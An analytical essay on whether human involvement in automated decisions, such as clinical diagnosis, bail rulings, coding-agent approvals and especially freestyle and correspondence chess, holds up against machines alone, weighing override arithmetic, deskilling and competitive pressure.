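# Does human involvement in decisions survive competition with machines?

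## What counts as human involvement, and when it helps

Human involvement in automated decisions means that people still have a part in choosing, approving or stopping what a machine does. Engineers have argued about it since the first automatic controls in factories and aircraft. Economists and lawyers study it in courts and hospitals, and chess players have tested it in something close to an experiment, with tournaments open to people, computers and teams of both. Machines now match or beat people at many individual tasks. It is still an open question whether a person working with a strong machine improves its results, and whether firms and armies that keep people in their decisions can survive competition from rivals that do not.

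An open contest is one that people, human–machine teams and machines on their own may all enter. In a human–machine team, which chess players call a "centaur", a person can choose, change or reject what the machine proposes. A machine-only entrant makes every decision during the contest, but people wrote its program, picked its training data, tested it and paid for the computers. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial control rooms, repeats an older observation that even highly automated power networks need people to supervise, adjust, maintain and extend them. A win for a machine-only entrant is therefore partly a win for its builders, and is evidence only that nobody had to step in during the contest.

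### Where a person can stand

Human involvement is most direct when the person chooses each action and the machine advises. It is less direct when the machine proposes an action and waits for approval, and less still when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. It is least direct when the person only designs the system and sets its limits beforehand. The step from approving to watching matters most, because the machine then acts even if the person does nothing.

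The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this kind to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. A more recent scale, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), has five roles for the user of an AI agent, meaning software that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. In the paper's running example, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI, and the model, tools and request stay the same in every role. An "operator" plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms. A "collaborator" edits the agent's plan, splits the work with it and can take over at any time. A "consultant" can pause the agent and ask for changes but may be unable to take control. An "approver" has a say only in risky situations specified in advance, and an "observer"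 can only monitor.

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. This seems right as a point about engineering, but it is much less clear whether a firm with rivals is free to make that decision.

A person's position on paper can also differ from the one she holds in practice. Human oversight means the ability to understand, stop or change what a machine does before harm is done. It is nominal when somebody formally approves decisions but lacks the time, information or skill to judge them. A high approval rate can hint at nominal oversight but doesn't prove it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands. The company cited the figure in explaining why it now lets the agent proceed without asking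 by default. Some users had already chosen to approve less before that change. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a report on an earlier study by the company, describes experienced users who stopped approving each action but interrupted more often when something looked unusual. They did not obviously oversee the agent any less by watching it instead of approving each action.

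### The override arithmetic

An override is a decision in which the person replaces the machine's choice with another. One line of arithmetic gives its effect on the team:

Team accuracy = machine accuracy + share of cases overridden × (human accuracy − machine accuracy)

Both accuracies inside the brackets refer only to the overridden cases. Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time and a person overrides it in 10% of cases. If the person is right on 80% of those cases and the machine would have been right on 70%, the team's accuracy rises by a tenth of ten points, to 96%. If the person is right on 60% of them and the machine would have been right on 90%, the team's accuracy falls by a tenth of thirty points, to 92%.

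The person's accuracy on the other 90% of cases never enters the sum. So somebody much weaker than the machine overall can still improve it, but only by knowing when to step in, and somebody nearly as good as the machine can drag it down by stepping in at the wrong moments. (Garry Kasparov's remark that a good process can matter more to a chess team than the strength of its human player is a version of the same point.)

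The condition is harder to meet than those figures suggest when a question has only two possible answers. In a game, two different moves may both be good, so the figures of 80% and 70% can both hold. On a yes-or-no question, replacing the machine's answer means reversing it, and exactly one of the two answers is right. The two figures can then both hold only if the 10% are cases that the person decides afresh, often reaching the same answer as the machine.

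In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove when outright reversals of the machine's answers make the team more accurate than either member alone. If the machine is more accurate than the person and the team always keeps an answer on which both agree, the team beats both members if and only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrules it.

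That is hard to do when the machine is good. A machine that is right 95% of the time makes five errors in a hundred answers. A person who reverses ten of the hundred can't improve on the machine even by catching all five errors, because the other five reversals spoil right answers. A person who reverses only four, and corrects three errors, raises accuracy to 97%. As the machine improves, there are fewer errors to find, but a mistaken reversal does the same harm.

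Campagner and colleagues tested their conditions on seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the machine's, and then gave a final one. In three studies, the unaided doctors were more accurate than the machine, and the final diagnoses were more accurate than either. In the other four, the machine was more accurate than the unaided doctors, and the final diagnoses were better than the doctors' first ones but less accurate than the machine's.

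Two of the studies illustrate the override sum. Radiologists reading knee scans gave a final answer different from the machine's in 452 of 1,548 readings. They were right in 203 of these and wrong in 249, which lowered accuracy by three points compared with the machine alone. Endoscopists judging video clips of growths in the bowel departed from the machine in 1,623 of 10,580 readings and were right in 1,199, a gain of about seven points over the machine and three over the unaided doctors. The knee study used a simulated machine, whose errors may not resemble those of a real product. It is arithmetically possible for a person who is less accurate than a machine to improve its results, but none of the seven studies found a case of this.

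The paper describes a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. The counts from the knee study better fit a different problem, which is that radiologists stubbornly kept their own answers even when the machine was right. When the radiologist was right at first and the machine was wrong, the radiologist kept the right answer in 202 of 223 readings. When the radiologist was wrong at first and the machine was right, the radiologist kept the wrong answer in 238 of 284.

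Bail hearings offer a larger test, with real consequences. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies an American city where judges see an algorithm's risk score and its recommendation to release or detain, and may override the recommendation. A simple comparison of outcomes is not possible, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date or committed a new offence if released. But cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so the economists could estimate how the algorithm would have done had it released the same share of defendants as each judge.

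On average, the judges' discretion raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin. The remaining 10%, who beat the algorithm, had similar years of experience and similar politics to their colleagues, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have done better because they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances when setting bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

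The psychologist Paul Meehl used the term "broken leg" for a case in which a person knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anybody who knows he broke his leg this morning should override it. Most of the judges thought they saw such exceptions far more often than they occurred.

Reviewers did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court rulings against people who never answered the claim. Those with an AI assistant generally outperformed both unaided reviewers and the assistant alone. They caught most of its wrong recommendations, and they gained more from the correct ones than they lost from the wrong ones they followed. People can also rely on machines too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), on human–computer teams in question answering, cites a systematic review that found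 this happens more often than relying on them too much. The knee radiologists would be an example of relying too little.

### How automation wears down the skill to step in

Operators need practice to know when to override a machine, and automation removes that practice. This problem is central to what Bainbridge called the ironies of automation. A designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Manual skill fades without use, and so does knowledge of the plant, since people retain what they retrieve often. Yet operators have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than normal. The first generation of supervisors may cope because they once did the job by hand, but their successors will never have done so. Losing a skill because a machine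 now does the work that kept it in practice is called deskilling.

Watching a machine is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments on attention in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the owners installed the computer because it judges better and faster than the operator, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Her remedies, which cost money, are regular spells of manual control, simulators, and machines that work at a pace and by methods their supervisors can follow, even where other methods would be more efficient. Operators may need the most training for the most successful systems, which seldom require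 them to intervene.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, is a separate fault that even fully practised experts can show. In the bowel study, doctors who had started with the right answer switched to the machine's wrong one in 540 of 1,494 readings. The team still did better overall, because its corrections outnumbered these losses. Automation bias therefore reduces what a person adds but does not always eliminate it.

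### The cost in time

So far the sums have counted only accuracy. A person also takes time, and a rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gives the price. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time that a decision takes, and everything else becomes *k* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

times faster. However large *k* grows, the result never exceeds 1/*h*. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen applied this to high-speed trading in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since revised): if a human overseer accounts for half the delay, then speeding up everything else can at most double the speed.

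If a machine needs ten seconds for a decision and its supervisor needs another ten, removing the supervisor halves the total time. If engineers then make the machine ten times faster, the decision takes eleven seconds with the supervisor and one second without her, so removing her makes the process eleven times faster. Each improvement to the machine therefore increases the relative speedup from removing her. Hiring more supervisors allows more decisions in parallel but doesn't shorten any of them. This matters only where rivals compete on speed, since a minute of human thought makes little difference in a contest that allows days for a move.

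Holden Karnofsky, who then ran a charity evaluator, had suggested that advanced AI could stay safe as a "tool" that, like Google Maps, would calculate the best option and display it, leaving a person to decide whether to act. Gwern replied that competition favours systems that act without approval. A firm using one doesn't have to wait for a person or pay one, and it may prefer a system that is worse in many respects if it is much faster or cheaper. Such systems may also become more capable, because a system that acts can seek out the data from which it learns most. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, and reached superhuman strength only by playing against itself. Gwern allowed that law, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters might slow the change, but said the pressure would always be there.

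Competitive pressure here means what an entrant or firm loses by being slower, costlier or weaker than its rivals. It can push each of them to drop a check that all would rather keep. This claim is plausible, and the cases can test it, but not everyone agrees with it. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that narrow tools would win out economically. Much earlier, Bainbridge expected substantial human involvement to last, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

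Gwern argues, in part, that a system that can act can never do worse than a tool, because it can always choose not to act. By the same reasoning, a human–machine team can never do worse than the machine alone, because the person can always accept the machine's proposal. Both arguments assume that whoever has the extra option knows when not to use it. Gwern accepts this assumption for machines that have enough data to learn from, but the bail judges are evidence against it for people.

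### A fair comparison

The fair comparison for a human–machine team is a machine-only entrant with the same total budget of money and time. Beating a machine with a smaller budget does not show that the person was worth including, because the money and time spent on the person could have gone to faster processors, a longer search, or several programs checking each other.

A reader's comment under Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar's *Cyborg Periods* (2023) defines these periods by the best way to split a $1,000 project budget between people and AI. A field is in its human period if all the money should go to people. It is in a mixed period if some should go to each, and this would still be true after a tenfold change in the price of either. It is in its machine period if all the money should go to AI, and moving even one dollar to a person would make the result worse. Applying the test requires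 deciding which costs count, and the obvious difficulty is how to treat the years of human work that went into building the machine.

The three periods come from Kulveit and Hadshar, who gave them slightly different names. In the human period, people clearly outperform machines. In the mixed period, which they call the cyborg period, teams of people and machines outperform either alone. In the machine period, the human contribution is "negligible to negative". They expected fields to pass through these periods at different times, and said a mixed period might be very short or never end. In 2023 they placed programming and trading in the mixed period and chess, Go and shogi in the machine period. They sorted fields by who performs best, which can differ from who decides, because a law can keep people in charge of a field where they add nothing and a race for speed can remove them from one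 where they would still help.

One reader objected even to the entry for chess. In correspondence chess, players consult computers for days over a single move, and the reader asked for clear evidence that the human contribution had become negligible.

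## Freestyle chess: human–machine teams against engines alone

Freestyle games last hours, where correspondence games last weeks or months, so a person has at most a few minutes per move to improve on a computer's play. The format grew out of Advanced Chess, in which two players compete with a computer each. Garry Kasparov, who had lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, tried it against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. Kasparov recalled the thought behind it in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010): "What if instead of human versus machine we played as partners?" He hoped it would lead to the best chess ever played.

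According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, Kasparov and Topalov could both consult engines (programs that search for good moves) and a large database of past games. They drew the six-game match 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier. The computers seem to have evened out the difference between them. But no engine competed on its own, so the match could not show whether a person improves an engine's play. León held such events until 2002. By June 2003, the organisers had stopped using computers, according to ChessBase's *A hand for Topalov* (2003).

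Eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008 allowed engines to compete alone. They were called the PAL/CSS tournaments after their sponsors, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele*, and were played on the chess company ChessBase's online server. Entrants could use any computer or book and consult any grandmaster. The first tournament produced the best-known result in freestyle chess.

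### The amateurs of 2005

An entrant called ZackS won the qualifier with 6 points out of 7 and the main tournament with 6.5 out of 8, each time a full point ahead of the field. Some spectators suspected that Kasparov himself was playing. In the final, ZackS beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had computers and a strong colleague to help him, by 2.5 to 1.5. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) then named the winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with three ordinary computers. Their chess ratings were 1685 and just under 1400, about a thousand points below some of the grandmasters they had outplayed. (A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against him. With a lead of a thousand points he should almost never drop a game.)

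Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone. He found it more remarkable that such a team was also superior to a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

The tournament reports support the first claim fairly well. The sponsors entered two versions of Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer that many expected to win. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that the 16-processor version, playing without human help, scored 3.5 out of 8 and came 24th. The 32-processor version, with a person intervening, scored only 4 out of 8, but its owners had installed new, partly tested software two days before the event. One engine, Dieb Fritz, reached the quarter-finals alone but lost there to the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev and his computer. In one of their games, Kosyrev blocked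 the centre so that White's bishop had no useful squares, and this won him the endgame about thirty moves later. The commentator in ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) thought no engine of the time could have planned so far ahead.

The second claim is weaker. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers, which suggests that strength at chess still helped considerably. Four days before the final, ChessBase told its readers that a grandmaster with a computer was the most powerful chess player on the planet. ZackS did beat an international master and then two grandmasters, all with computers, but the final had only one decisive game, and the other three were draws. Nobody measured the grandmasters' process, and most of the leading entrants did not disclose their methods, so the main evidence that the grandmasters' process was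 inferior is that they lost.

The two men were "weak" only in the sense that they were amateurs at ordinary chess, and they were probably among the most practised people in the world at freestyle chess. Stephen had played more than 10,000 games between engines on the server before the tournament, and both men knew how each of their programs tended to misjudge a position. They explained in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005) that they usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, divided the lines between them, and compared the engines' evaluations of the promising ones. In the decisive game against Dobrov, Stephen's preparation lasted until move 17. At move 23 they rejected the move that nearly every engine preferred, because they thought another would force Dobrov to misplace his queen before he could advance his central pawns.

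By contrast, a team running Hydra won the second event, the programmer Vasik Rajlich came second with his engine Rybka, and Rybka playing unassisted came third. The organisers had given each side 45 minutes plus five seconds a move. They planned to return to 60 minutes plus fifteen seconds a move for the third event, so that people could play "a more constructive role", as Nickel put it in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. How much a person adds to a chess engine therefore depends partly on the time limit the organisers choose.

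### Regan's measurements

Tournament places are a crude measure of strength when the field is mixed and everybody plays only a few games. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, measured the quality of the moves instead. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 revision of an older study, he used the engine Stockfish 4 to analyze the games and recorded how often each entrant played the move it rated best. He also recorded the average error, meaning how much lower Stockfish rated the move played than its top choice. A third measure scaled the error to the state of the game, because players err more when one side is well ahead.

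The older study used Rybka 3 to evaluate the moves. Many of the teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, so a high rate of agreement might have meant only that related programs tend to choose the same moves. Stockfish 4 came out five years after the last PAL/CSS event, which reduces that concern.

Regan compared 850 performances by PAL/CSS freestyle entrants with 849 by engines in tournaments and test matches from the same years. The freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places for agreement, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. They took slightly less than half of the top places on both measures of error.

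One reason for the split is that the engines with the smallest errors played under longer time limits. Their games came from matches run by a testing group, CEGT, which allowed each engine two hours for the first 40 moves. In most freestyle events, entrants had 60 to 90 minutes plus a few seconds a move. The extra time probably improved the engines' moves.

*Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014), a study of three PAL/CSS finals, gives a second reason. It used a statistical model to predict how often a player of a given strength would choose the judge's favourite move in each set of positions. For a player rated 3050, the prediction was 65.0% in the positions from the finals and 59.5% in those from the engines' own games. The same player would agree with the judge more often in the freestyle games because those positions left fewer reasonable choices. Some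 of the lead on agreement therefore came from style, since people steered the games towards early crises in which one move stood out, while engines on their own played more patiently.

The same study estimated playing strength from the quality of the moves. It rated the finalists at 3106 and the leading engines of 2007–08 at 2985, a lead of 121 points. But the engines' games were much longer, and when the researchers excluded everything after move 60, the lead shrank to 56 points (3112 against 3056). That is still about two and a half times the margin that chance would typically produce, so the finalists probably played better than the engines of their day. It is harder to say how much of this was due to the people, because each engine ran on a single processor core while the best teams used several programs and often several computers.

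Within about five years, engines alone had caught up with the best human–machine teams of 2007–08. Engines in a leading 2013 competition were rated 3096 over the first 60 moves, too close to the earlier finalists to tell them apart. Finding out whether people could still improve on the newer engines required another tournament.

### The Freestyle Battle 2014

InfinityChess, another online server, held a freestyle tournament from February to April 2014, with $20,000 in prizes. Thirty invited entrants each played all the others, with 90 minutes a game plus fifteen seconds a move. Before every round, an entrant could choose to play as a team, entering moves by hand, or to let an engine play automatically, starting from an opening book (a stored file of prepared first moves). Sixteen always played as teams, nine mostly did, and only two let an engine play every game.

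Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reported on the event as its director after 18 of the 29 rounds. Teams and engines had by then met in 96 games. The teams had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, which made the score 53.5 to 42.5 in their favour, or 55.7%. The standard formula converts this to a rating difference:

400 × log₁₀(0.557 / 0.443) ≈ 40 points

Given this mix of wins, draws and losses, the standard error of the score (the typical size of its chance variation) is about 3.1 percentage points. The teams scored 5.7 percentage points above even, or about 1.8 standard errors. If the two sides were equally strong, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in fifteen. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater because the same few engines played many of the games.

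The teams were also lucky to have White, which moves first and has a small advantage, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White. At those rates, they would have scored 54.4% if they had played each colour equally often, a lead of about 31 rating points and only 1.5 standard errors above an even score. Nickel inferred that the teams' advantage came mainly from exploiting a good opening and almost vanished without one.

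It also depended on which engine they faced:

| Engine | Games | Team wins | Draws | Team losses | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (several versions) | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |

Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran Cryptic, a private engine, on unusually powerful machines, and the human–machine teams only broke even against it. Thirty games are too few to prove much, but they are the tournament's closest comparison with a well-funded machine, and they show no visible advantage from human involvement.

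Nickel listed what people contributed. They decided how long to think about each move and which lines to examine more deeply. They compared engines that disagreed, chose between moves that the engines rated equally, and applied what they knew about pawn structures and long-term plans. They could also prepare for a particular opponent. Alvin Alcala, the eventual runner-up, knew that the entrant Akhtar was an engine playing automatically and that another player had already beaten it in a certain line of the French Defence. He chose the same line (Ang, 2014, *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*). The engine varied its moves slightly, but Alcala reused the earlier winner's plan and won.

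Human involvement hurt teams mostly through lost time and slips. A person takes time to compare programs and enter moves, while an engine following its opening book replies at once and gains fifteen seconds with every move. An engine also calculates without interruption during its opponent's turn, and sometimes finds a key move that a team has underestimated or overlooked. In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, Molina (2014) found five games in the tournament in which a blunder had clearly changed the result. Two were slips of the mouse, one was a mistyped move, one was a software bug, and in the fifth a player lost an endgame that was a known draw. He listed ten more games in which similar accidents had less certain effects. Without these fifteen games, he wrote, the top two entrants no longer had a big lead over the third.

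A game from the ninth round shows how hard it was to know when to distrust an engine. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had a queen check that led to a winning attack. Several engines rated it as roughly equal, he trusted them, and the game ended in a draw. When Nickel later analysed the position, Houdini 4 took 80 minutes to rank the check first and Stockfish took three. But once he entered the check and the next few obvious moves, Stockfish found the winning idea in about half a minute. A player who suspected the check was strong could have confirmed it in time by entering those moves. Günes's opponent, who was watching a third engine, Komodo, saw the danger while Günes was still thinking.

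Intagrand, a team of four that included a specialist in opening books, won the tournament with 20.5 points out of 29, a point ahead of Alcala, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). The win is weak evidence for teams in general, because five-sixths of the field played mainly or entirely as teams and one of them was always likely to come first. Most entrants could switch between playing as a team and letting an engine play, so the final table doesn't show how teams scored against engines. In a footnote on their first look at the games, Regan and colleagues wrote that people were still making the play more forcing, but possibly no longer better than that of current engines alone.

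### The Ultimate Challenge and the trouble with draws

By the time InfinityChess held its Ultimate Challenge in 2017, again for $20,000, only about a third of the sixty or so players registered before the start were freestylers. The most detailed figures are unofficial performance ratings that a participant, Ozymandias, posted on a computer-chess forum during the tournament, in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. After 20 games, an engine entrant called Zor had 11.5 points and a rating of 2600. One entrant was rated one point higher, based on a single drawn game. Another engine entrant, Soloman, was rated 2594, and the best three teams were rated 2589, 2588 and 2587.

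These differences are tiny, and the table has problems. Ozymandias discarded forfeited games and disconnections, and corrected results that he attributed to blunders, most of them slips of the mouse. That makes sense for measuring the quality of play, but such slips are a risk of having a person enter the moves, so leaving them out makes the teams look better than they were. He also found eight games in which the server had recorded the wrong playing mode. He thought Zor had been lucky to face two very weak opponents, the second of whom lost in a game that followed the same line as the first's up to move 26.

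Zor's lead in this table does not prove that it won. The organisers said during the event that Zor would probably stay ahead on tie-breaks if anybody caught up, and Ozymandias complained that they had changed the tie-break rule in Zor's favour. After the tournament, in a discussion headed *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias referred to the first two players as centaurs and called the gap between them and the best engines "negligible". He still believed that a team played better than an engine, but by so little that choosing between them had become a matter of style. Both of his accounts place the best teams and the best engines close together, but neither settles which finished first.

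About 89% of the games were draws. At that rate, even a side that won every decisive game would score only 55.5%, which corresponds to a lead of 38 rating points. A side that won two-thirds of the decisive games would score just under 52% and would have to play about 325 games before its lead reached two standard errors. The regular entrants had played 20 games each, over which chance alone typically moves a score by about three-quarters of a point. Zor's lead over the best teams was half a point.

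The many draws show that, at this speed, well-equipped teams and engines seldom made mistakes that their opponents could punish. They don't show that teams and engines are equally strong, because a small advantage would almost never decide a game. They also don't show whether the people contributed anything. A person who accepted every suggestion from a good engine would draw nearly all his games, and so might one who kept finding better moves in positions that were already safe. A player can also draw a game he could have won, as Günes did in 2014. Players in correspondence chess have had the same trouble interpreting draws.

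Thomas Zipproth, who maintains an opening book called Cerebellum, wrote in the same discussion that most of the wins came from errors in opening books or from games against a small group of weak entrants. He added that with so many draws, a mouse slip or a lost connection could matter more than anything the engines did. The override arithmetic gives a similar result when the machine is very accurate. Zipproth suggested making everyone start from riskier openings, such as the King's Gambit, which would produce more wins and losses, making any difference easier to detect.

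One entrant in the discussion disagreed that people had become superfluous. He said he had won games playing with engines by using his own opening analysis and by choosing, among several moves the engines liked, the one he felt would lead to an attack. Ozymandias examined two of his wins and thought the opponent's prepared opening moves had contributed heavily to both losses.

### Programs that do the choosing

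*Gwern about centaurs* quotes Gwern as saying that the era of human–machine teams in chess lasted "barely a decade", and that any sensible observer should have foreseen that the person would become a net liability. The dates fit reasonably well if one counts from León to the last PAL/CSS event. But the tournament evidence doesn't show that the person became a net liability. Teams were probably a little ahead of engines alone in 2014, and in 2017 the difference was too small to measure.

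Engines have since taken over part of the person's job. In 2005 Cramton and Stephen spent much of their time deciding which of their programs to believe, and nine years later Nickel's list still included comparing engines. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* describes a system by Tom Zahavy and colleagues that combines up to ten versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, each trained towards a different strategy. When one approach makes no progress, the system switches to another. It played better than AlphaZero alone and did better on puzzles by the mathematician Roger Penrose that are hard for ordinary engines. Disagreement between engines still seems useful, but a person no longer has to settle it.

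Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) return to the PAL/CSS teams in *Modeling the Centaur* to study how such a partnership could work. People in an ordinary team learn who is better at what by talking to each other. But when a neural network gives no reasons for its moves, a player has to learn its weaknesses by watching it play, as Stephen did over his 10,000 games.

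## Correspondence chess: a contest that kept its human players

Correspondence players, who now send most of their moves through an internet server, have days for each move, while freestyle players had minutes. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) runs the world championship, and the table of its *World Championship 29 Final* shows typical conditions. Each player had 50 days for every ten moves, an average of five days a move, plus 45 days of leave a year. All 17 finalists played each other at the same time, so each had to divide those days among sixteen games. The final began in June 2015 and ended in September 2018.

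Over-the-board chess bans engines, but nobody can watch a correspondence player at home for three years. The correspondence federation allows engines, and its rules in force since January require every rated event to allow them (ICCF, 2026). Its 2023 rules also required players to decide their own moves. Each person may hold only one account, "whether run manually and/or automatically". The wording suggests the federation knows that a player might leave an engine to play under their name. It would have trouble telling such a player from one who studied every position and then agreed with the engine.

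Correspondence chess is not quite an open contest, because a machine cannot enter in its own name. A person is responsible for every move but might only type in what a machine chose. Because the rules require human players, their presence is not evidence that they improve the play.

### How the wins disappeared

Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd championship, describes the change in Edwards (2023), *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. Hans Berliner won the 5th championship, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses, and finished three points ahead of the field. As late as 1996, Edwards won a North American event with a margin of nine. The engines on sale then were too weak to matter much. Winners' margins have since shrunk to almost nothing:

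| Final | Winner's wins minus losses | Drawn games |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 12 | – |
| 24th | 6 | – |
| 29th | 3 | 123 of 136 |
| 32nd | 2 | 119 of 136 |
| 33rd | 1 (ten players) | 126 of 136 |
| 34th | undecided | every game finished by August 2026 |

Marjan Šemrl's six wins and ten draws in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* fall about halfway down the slope.

The 32nd final had 119 draws, which the blog post *A Top Corrspondence Player Reveals His Secrets* (2025) puts at 87.5% of games. That is lower than the 90% in the 29th final only because one finalist seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, many of them from satisfactory positions, according to The Spectator. One of Edwards's two wins came against him, and the other came from a blunder so trivial that the opponent had probably registered the wrong move. The 120 games without the forfeiting player produced 118 draws (98%), one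 ordinary win and Edwards's win from that blunder.

The 33rd final had no ordinary wins. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, attributed all ten decisive games to the sudden death of Aleksandr Dronov, who had won the 29th final. Ten opponents received a point for their unfinished games against him and shared the world title. The other six missed the title because they had already drawn with him. Two of the ten champions had drawn with each other in fifteen moves by repeating the position, as shown in a forum thread begun by Uski (2023), *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*. Since January 2026, the federation has sent most such unfinished games to adjudicators.

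Only 15 people started the 34th final in December 2024, because the federation could not find 17 qualified players willing to play. In the next edition of his report, dated 23 August 2026, Tani (2026) wrote that 54% of the games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!" That is about 57 of the 105 games. The remaining games may be more likely to produce a winner, since players often agree to a draw early when the position is level and play on when one of them sees a chance to win.

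However, people still play correspondence chess. Entries for the championship's preliminary round rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026, though entries for the federation's norm tournaments, in which players qualify for titles, fell from 1,086 in 2024 to 1,000 in 2025.

### A line beyond the engines' horizon

Edwards's clearest example of what a person could add comes from a game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, played before neural-network engines became dominant. The first twenty moves followed a line in a 2014 opening book. The book's next move was for White to castle, which engines of the time rated highly because it left White a pawn ahead. But it led to an ending where each side had a queen and one bishop, with the bishops on opposite colours. White's bishop could never attack a dark square, so Black could block White's progress there and hold the draw.

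Edwards moved a rook instead. This led to an ending with rooks in place of queens, still with opposite-coloured bishops, which he judged to be winning. An engine of that period searched a limited number of moves ahead and then estimated who stood better. It counted a pawn in White's favour in the line Edwards rejected, although that pawn could not win the game, and it could not search far enough ahead to find the win in the line he chose. White's king eventually walked deep into Black's position and captured a pawn on move 66, 45 moves after the rook move.

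Edwards only had to recognise which ending Black could block and which Black could not, rather than calculate all 45 moves. Engines could help with the shorter calculations along the way. To override an engine usefully, a player has to know in what kind of position it is likely to be wrong, and Edwards did. However, the claim that engines missed the idea is his own, and he gives no settings or evaluations that would let anyone check it.

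Engines such as Leela and Stockfish 16 now evaluate positions with neural networks trained on large numbers of examples, whereas older programs used formulas written by hand. The new engines still search ahead, but their networks can often recognise a blocked ending or a slow advantage many moves before the search would reach the result. When Edwards ran his favourite old correspondence games through these engines, he found serious errors in almost every game.

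He thought the main hope left for people might be very long manoeuvres in positions where the pawns are fixed. His game against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final shows how slim that hope is. He wanted to force Black to advance a pawn to b3, after which he expected to break through on the other side of the board. It took him 37 moves to force the pawn forward one square, to b5. The next advance would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules of chess. He changed his plan, and the game ended in a draw on move 119. According to The Spectator, he spent thousands of hours trying to win a single game in that final, presumably this one.

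Neural networks cannot explain all the draws, because Edwards dates the change to about 2021, and 90% of the games in the 29th final had already been drawn by 2018. *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (Edwards, 2023) gives several other causes. Nearly all the leading players have powerful computers and know how to use them. They have also dropped doubtful openings, and they defend well when an opponent does get an edge. Players can also consult tablebases, which contain the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces.

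### Planning or processors

Players who believe that people still matter usually mention openings and long plans. In the interview *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* (Carter, 2023), Edwards called computers "miserable planners" and said he studied old games with similar pawn structures to find plans that engines missed. His paper includes a win over Evgeny Lobanov, the reigning Russian champion, in which he played a new twelfth move he had prepared before the game. A shallow search suggested that the move lost a piece, and only a deeper one showed its strength. He described the move as "human inspired and computer confirmed", so his contribution was to have the engine search more deeply into a move it would otherwise have discarded.

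The blog post's summary of his advice is more mundane. Players should buy good hardware and change the engine's default settings. They should spend their time on games where the evaluation already favours them, trying dozens of lines to improve it, and ignore positions the engine rates as exactly level. This may well be good advice, but most of it is about dividing up computer time, and a program could follow it too.

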